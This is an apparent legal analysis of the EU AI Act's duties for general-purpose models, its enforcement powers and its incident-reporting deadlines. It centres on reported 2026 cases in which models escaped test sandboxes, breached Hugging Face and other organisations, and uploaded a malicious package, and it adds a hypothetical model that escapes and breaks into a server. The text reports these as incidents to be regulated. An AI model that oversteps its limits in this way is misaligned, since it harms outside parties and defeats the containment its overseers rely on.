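Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, post-market monitoring ends when the model's retirement from the market takes effect. The six-month reports end then too, since they cover only models available on the market. Every version from one pre-training run counts as the same model, so to end both, M's provider would have to stop selling the original, M 1.1 and all the other versions.

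The duty to assess risk may last longer. The European Commission counts a model's "use" as part of its lifecycle, along with its development and market availability. If the provider's engineers still use M after it is retired, or a customer still runs a copy on its own servers, the Commission could argue that the lifecycle has not ended. The provider could reply that a duty with no clear end is disproportionate, especially if only a few old copies remain. Neither the guidelines nor the Code sets an end date for the duty.

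It is even harder to determine when the duty to monitor a model ends if its weights have been published. M's provider can switch off its API, but a company that has published a model's weights cannot take back copies that people already have, and other companies may continue to offer the model to customers in the EU. The Code refers to the model's retirement "from being made available on the market" without specifying who must stop supplying it. On a strict reading, the original provider must keep monitoring as long as anyone sells access in the EU, while a more lenient reading ends its duty when it stops supplying the model, even if others continue.

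The strict reading fits the purpose of monitoring better, because the risk remains. But the provider could do little about a new danger beyond warning people and helping them defend themselves. It therefore has a strong reason to test thoroughly before it publishes the weights, while it can still withhold them.

The Code is clearer about when two related duties end. Signatories must protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. They must also keep detailed records of their evaluations for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. M's provider must therefore keep them until at least 1 March 2037, even if it retires M much earlier.

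## Models break out during testing: the 2026 inquiries

In summer 2026, AI models from several companies attacked real computer systems during tests that should have been isolated. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models.

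Anthropic's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt at concealment.

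These companies were testing their models, as Article 55 requires. The Commission would probably complain that they had not properly assessed the risks of the tests themselves. That complaint fits best under Article 55(1)(b), which covers risks from a model's development. Point (d), on cybersecurity, fits less well because it is mainly about protecting a model from attacks, not about attacks by the model.

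### Was the model already on the market?

The exemption in Article 2(8) covers testing only before a model is placed on the market. If a provider was already selling a model in the EU when the model attacked someone, the exemption no longer applied, and the provider had to assess the model's risks under Article 55. It could still argue that its precautions were reasonable, but not that its tests were exempt from the Act.

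The provider of an unreleased model has a much stronger defence. It can cite Article 2(8) and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, and the Commission would have to rely on its contested view that the duties apply during development.

The Commission could also argue that the attack turned the exercise into testing in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) does not exempt. Article 3(57) complicates this argument by defining such testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. A model that reaches a stranger's server by accident is outside the simulation, but its provider did not intend to test it there. The Commission might answer that a company shouldn't benefit from an exemption for laboratory work if it failed to contain that work.

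A provider might also be testing an unreleased version of a model already on sale. Suppose M's provider tests M's reasoning version in August 2027, a month before releasing it, and that version attacks a hospital. Under the Commission's one-model rule, M has been on the market since March, so the exemption has ended for all its versions. The rule usually benefits providers, but here it would take away their best defence.

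Classifying the real incidents requires the date of each test and the date the model first went on the EU market. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, which Anthropic released for general use on 9 June 2026. If that release included the EU, only tests of Mythos 5 before that date involved an unreleased model. Anthropic's first disclosure came seven weeks after the release, but the tests could have taken place before or after it. For OpenAI, the classification depends on which models were running and whether they came from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale. The two companies may therefore have different defences, and Anthropic's may vary by incident.

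### From information requests to planned investigations

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026. Borak reports that the Commission sent more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia information requests about safety, security and how they train their models. The requests came a few weeks after the first incidents, and by then OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to an earlier report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

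Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, discussed the requests in two speeches in October. On 9 October she addressed the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports her saying that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models and covered three topics. One was security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* web page records that the panel was holding a special meeting that day on loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and models that improve themselves. *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Virkkunen also considered the existing rules adequate to deal with rogue agents.

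In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and listed the three topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. She named no companies. The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews report, both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

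By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about effects in the EU matters because the Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the Union market. The Commission would have a weaker case if a model had attacked only American servers, even though the same failure could easily have reached European ones.

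Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc wrote on 6 December that they could begin that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so it had not confirmed any plan to open proceedings.

According to Constantin, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The lawyers' argument is strong for an unreleased model but fails for one already on sale. The sources' argument depends on whether the duty to assess risk applies during development.

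The Commission might avoid that dispute if the company later released the model. It could then allege that the company had released the model without properly considering what the incident revealed. The breach would date from the release, when Article 55 undoubtedly applied, and the test would only be evidence of that breach.

Companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for a failure that began and ended in July 2026. Its power to fine them began on 2 August, and EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. Until that date, the AI Office also presumed that signatories of the Code were acting in good faith. The Commission would have a stronger case if the failure continued after that date, for example because a company kept using the same flawed test environment into the autumn.

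### What the Commission can do

The Act gives the Commission four main powers over providers of general-purpose models.

1. **Requests for information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documents that providers must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider.
2. **Evaluations (Article 92).** The AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, after consulting the AI Board. It may do this to check compliance if the information from Article 91 requests is insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.
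3. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines (Article 101).** The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives false or incomplete information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure.

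This order gave the AI Office a good reason to send formal requests in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases even though it already had some material, because documents that a company volunteers are not a response to an Article 91 request. If the replies are also insufficient, the AI Office can test the models to check compliance. The Commission can fine a company for breaching Article 55 without evaluating its models first.

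The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, including access to the model's weights and the servers that run it. It can also require the provider to switch off logging, so that the company cannot watch the tests. When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the most experienced evaluators, since AI companies are their main customers.

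The Commission may use these powers before it opens formal proceedings. At that stage it may also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if the case is urgent and there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. A provider might challenge this power in court. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine, but an order to stop selling a model is arguably more than a procedural arrangement.

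Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets a five-year limit for imposing the fine, which runs from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from its end.

Some campaigners want the Commission to use all these powers. Uuk describes an open letter from three civil society organisations that calls for the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell support the letter, which also urges the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers report about their computing power and test results. The AI Office may struggle to do this soon. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to the headline of Pisonero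 Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and they have more than 30 companies' replies to consider.

### Can the Commission evaluate a model before release?

When the enforcement powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission "can evaluate models before release". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* is less definite. It doesn't mention evaluation before release or limit evaluations to models on the market. But it covers only general-purpose AI models, and the definition of that term excludes models still in development.

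On a literal reading, the Commission could not demand access to M on 8 February 2027, three weeks before launch. On the Commission's reading, M's provider already has duties during development, so the AI Office must be able to check whether it is meeting them. The press claim therefore fairly describes the Commission's probable position, but a provider could contest that position. Contesting it by refusing access would be risky, because the Commission could fine the provider if a court later agreed with the Commission.

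Article 92 also allows the AI Office to discuss internal testing and safeguards with a provider before requesting access to its model. M's provider could agree to an early test during those discussions without conceding that the Commission had the power to require one.

The Commission does not approve models before they go on sale, though the claim could also give that impression. In July 2026, Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced models must undergo evaluation before they reach the EU market, but Article 55 requires the provider to do the evaluation. In the action plan, the European Commission (2026) promises to step up the EU's capacity to evaluate frontier AI before release. Virkkunen aims to have the new capacity operational by 2027. It would make early testing by officials more practical, but it would not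 give the Commission the legal power to approve models.

### Reporting deadlines for serious incidents

Signatories of the Code agree to report serious incidents under Article 55 by deadlines that depend on the type of harm. Suppose M escapes during its launch tests on 8 February 2027 and breaks into a software company's server, and its provider finds out on Wednesday 10 February. The table gives the deadlines for this breach and for other kinds of harm.

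| Harm | First report due within | Deadline for M |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Friday 12 February |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's weights | 5 days | Monday 15 February |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Saturday 20 February |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | Thursday 25 February |

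The reporting period starts when the signatory learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. A company that rarely reads its test logs might therefore learn of an attack months later and still report it on time, although it would then have to explain its poor monitoring. The signatory must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days.

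The commitment covers the entire lifecycle, so it includes incidents before launch. Providers may still dispute whether an escape is a "serious incident". The Act's definition, which was written for AI systems, covers the other harms in the table but does not expressly mention cyberattacks. If M entered the server but damaged nothing, its provider could argue that the legal duty did not apply. As a signatory, the provider would find this harder to argue, because the Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately. Non-signatories have no fixed reporting deadline, but the AI Office would probably judge them by the Code's deadlines.

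### How an incident leads to a new assessment

M is still unreleased on 10 February, so there is no Model Report to update. But its provider is in the middle of the full assessment and must take the incident into account before deciding whether M's risks are acceptable.

In the break-in, M defeated a real company's defences, which is better evidence of its ability than success against a practice target. M may also have continued despite signs that the target was real. The provider would need to add a scenario in which M harms outsiders while working on a legitimate task, and test how M behaves when the evidence contradicts its instructions. The provider would have to secure the test environment first, because the new tests could otherwise cause another incident.

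If the provider repaired the environment by Monday 15 February and allowed 20 business days for a new round of cyber tests, the round would end on Friday 12 March. The provider would then have to move the launch from 1 March to 15 March or later. It could shorten the round if it had good reason to, but it could not put off the investigation until after the launch.

If M escaped in June 2027 instead, after its launch, the reporting deadlines would be the same. M would need a new full assessment within a reasonable time, but only if the incident undermined the justification in its Model Report. The AI Office would probably watch sales closely in the meantime, because customers could be using a model with the same dangerous tendencies.

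### What a ruling would settle

A case about a model already on the market could end in a large fine without clarifying companies' duties before release, because a court would not need to interpret Article 2(8). This would be the easier case for the Commission to win, since it would only have to show that the provider had assessed the model's risks badly.

If the model was unreleased, a court would probably have to decide whether Article 55 binds a company during development. A ruling for the Commission would give its lifecycle approach much stronger legal support. The Commission could then act against a company that ran dangerous tests, or gave its staff a powerful model, without first assessing the risks. It would also have a strong argument for using Article 92 before launch.

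A ruling for the company would make the Commission wait until the model reached the market before acting. The company would still have to evaluate the model before launch, but the Commission could no longer fine anyone merely for testing too late during training. Compliance with the Code's schedule for that period would depend mostly on signatories' willingness to keep their promises.

Neither ruling would settle how often to test. The incidents concern the precautions a company should take before a risky evaluation, and a court could rule on those without choosing between monthly tests and tests at each doubling of compute. If companies are liable for accidents during testing, they might also avoid the most realistic tests. The Commission could reduce that risk by penalising careless containment and treating prompt reporting as a mitigating factor.

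The cases may never reach a court. If a provider offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to make the offer binding and take no further action. OpenAI or Anthropic might promise better isolation for their tests and more outside supervision, which could improve safety sooner than a lawsuit would. But a settlement would bind only the company that made it and leave the meaning of Article 2(8) unresolved. If the Commission imposes a fine, the company can challenge it before the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. That usually takes years, so M's provider will have to plan its tests for the March 2027 launch without a court ruling on Article 2(8).
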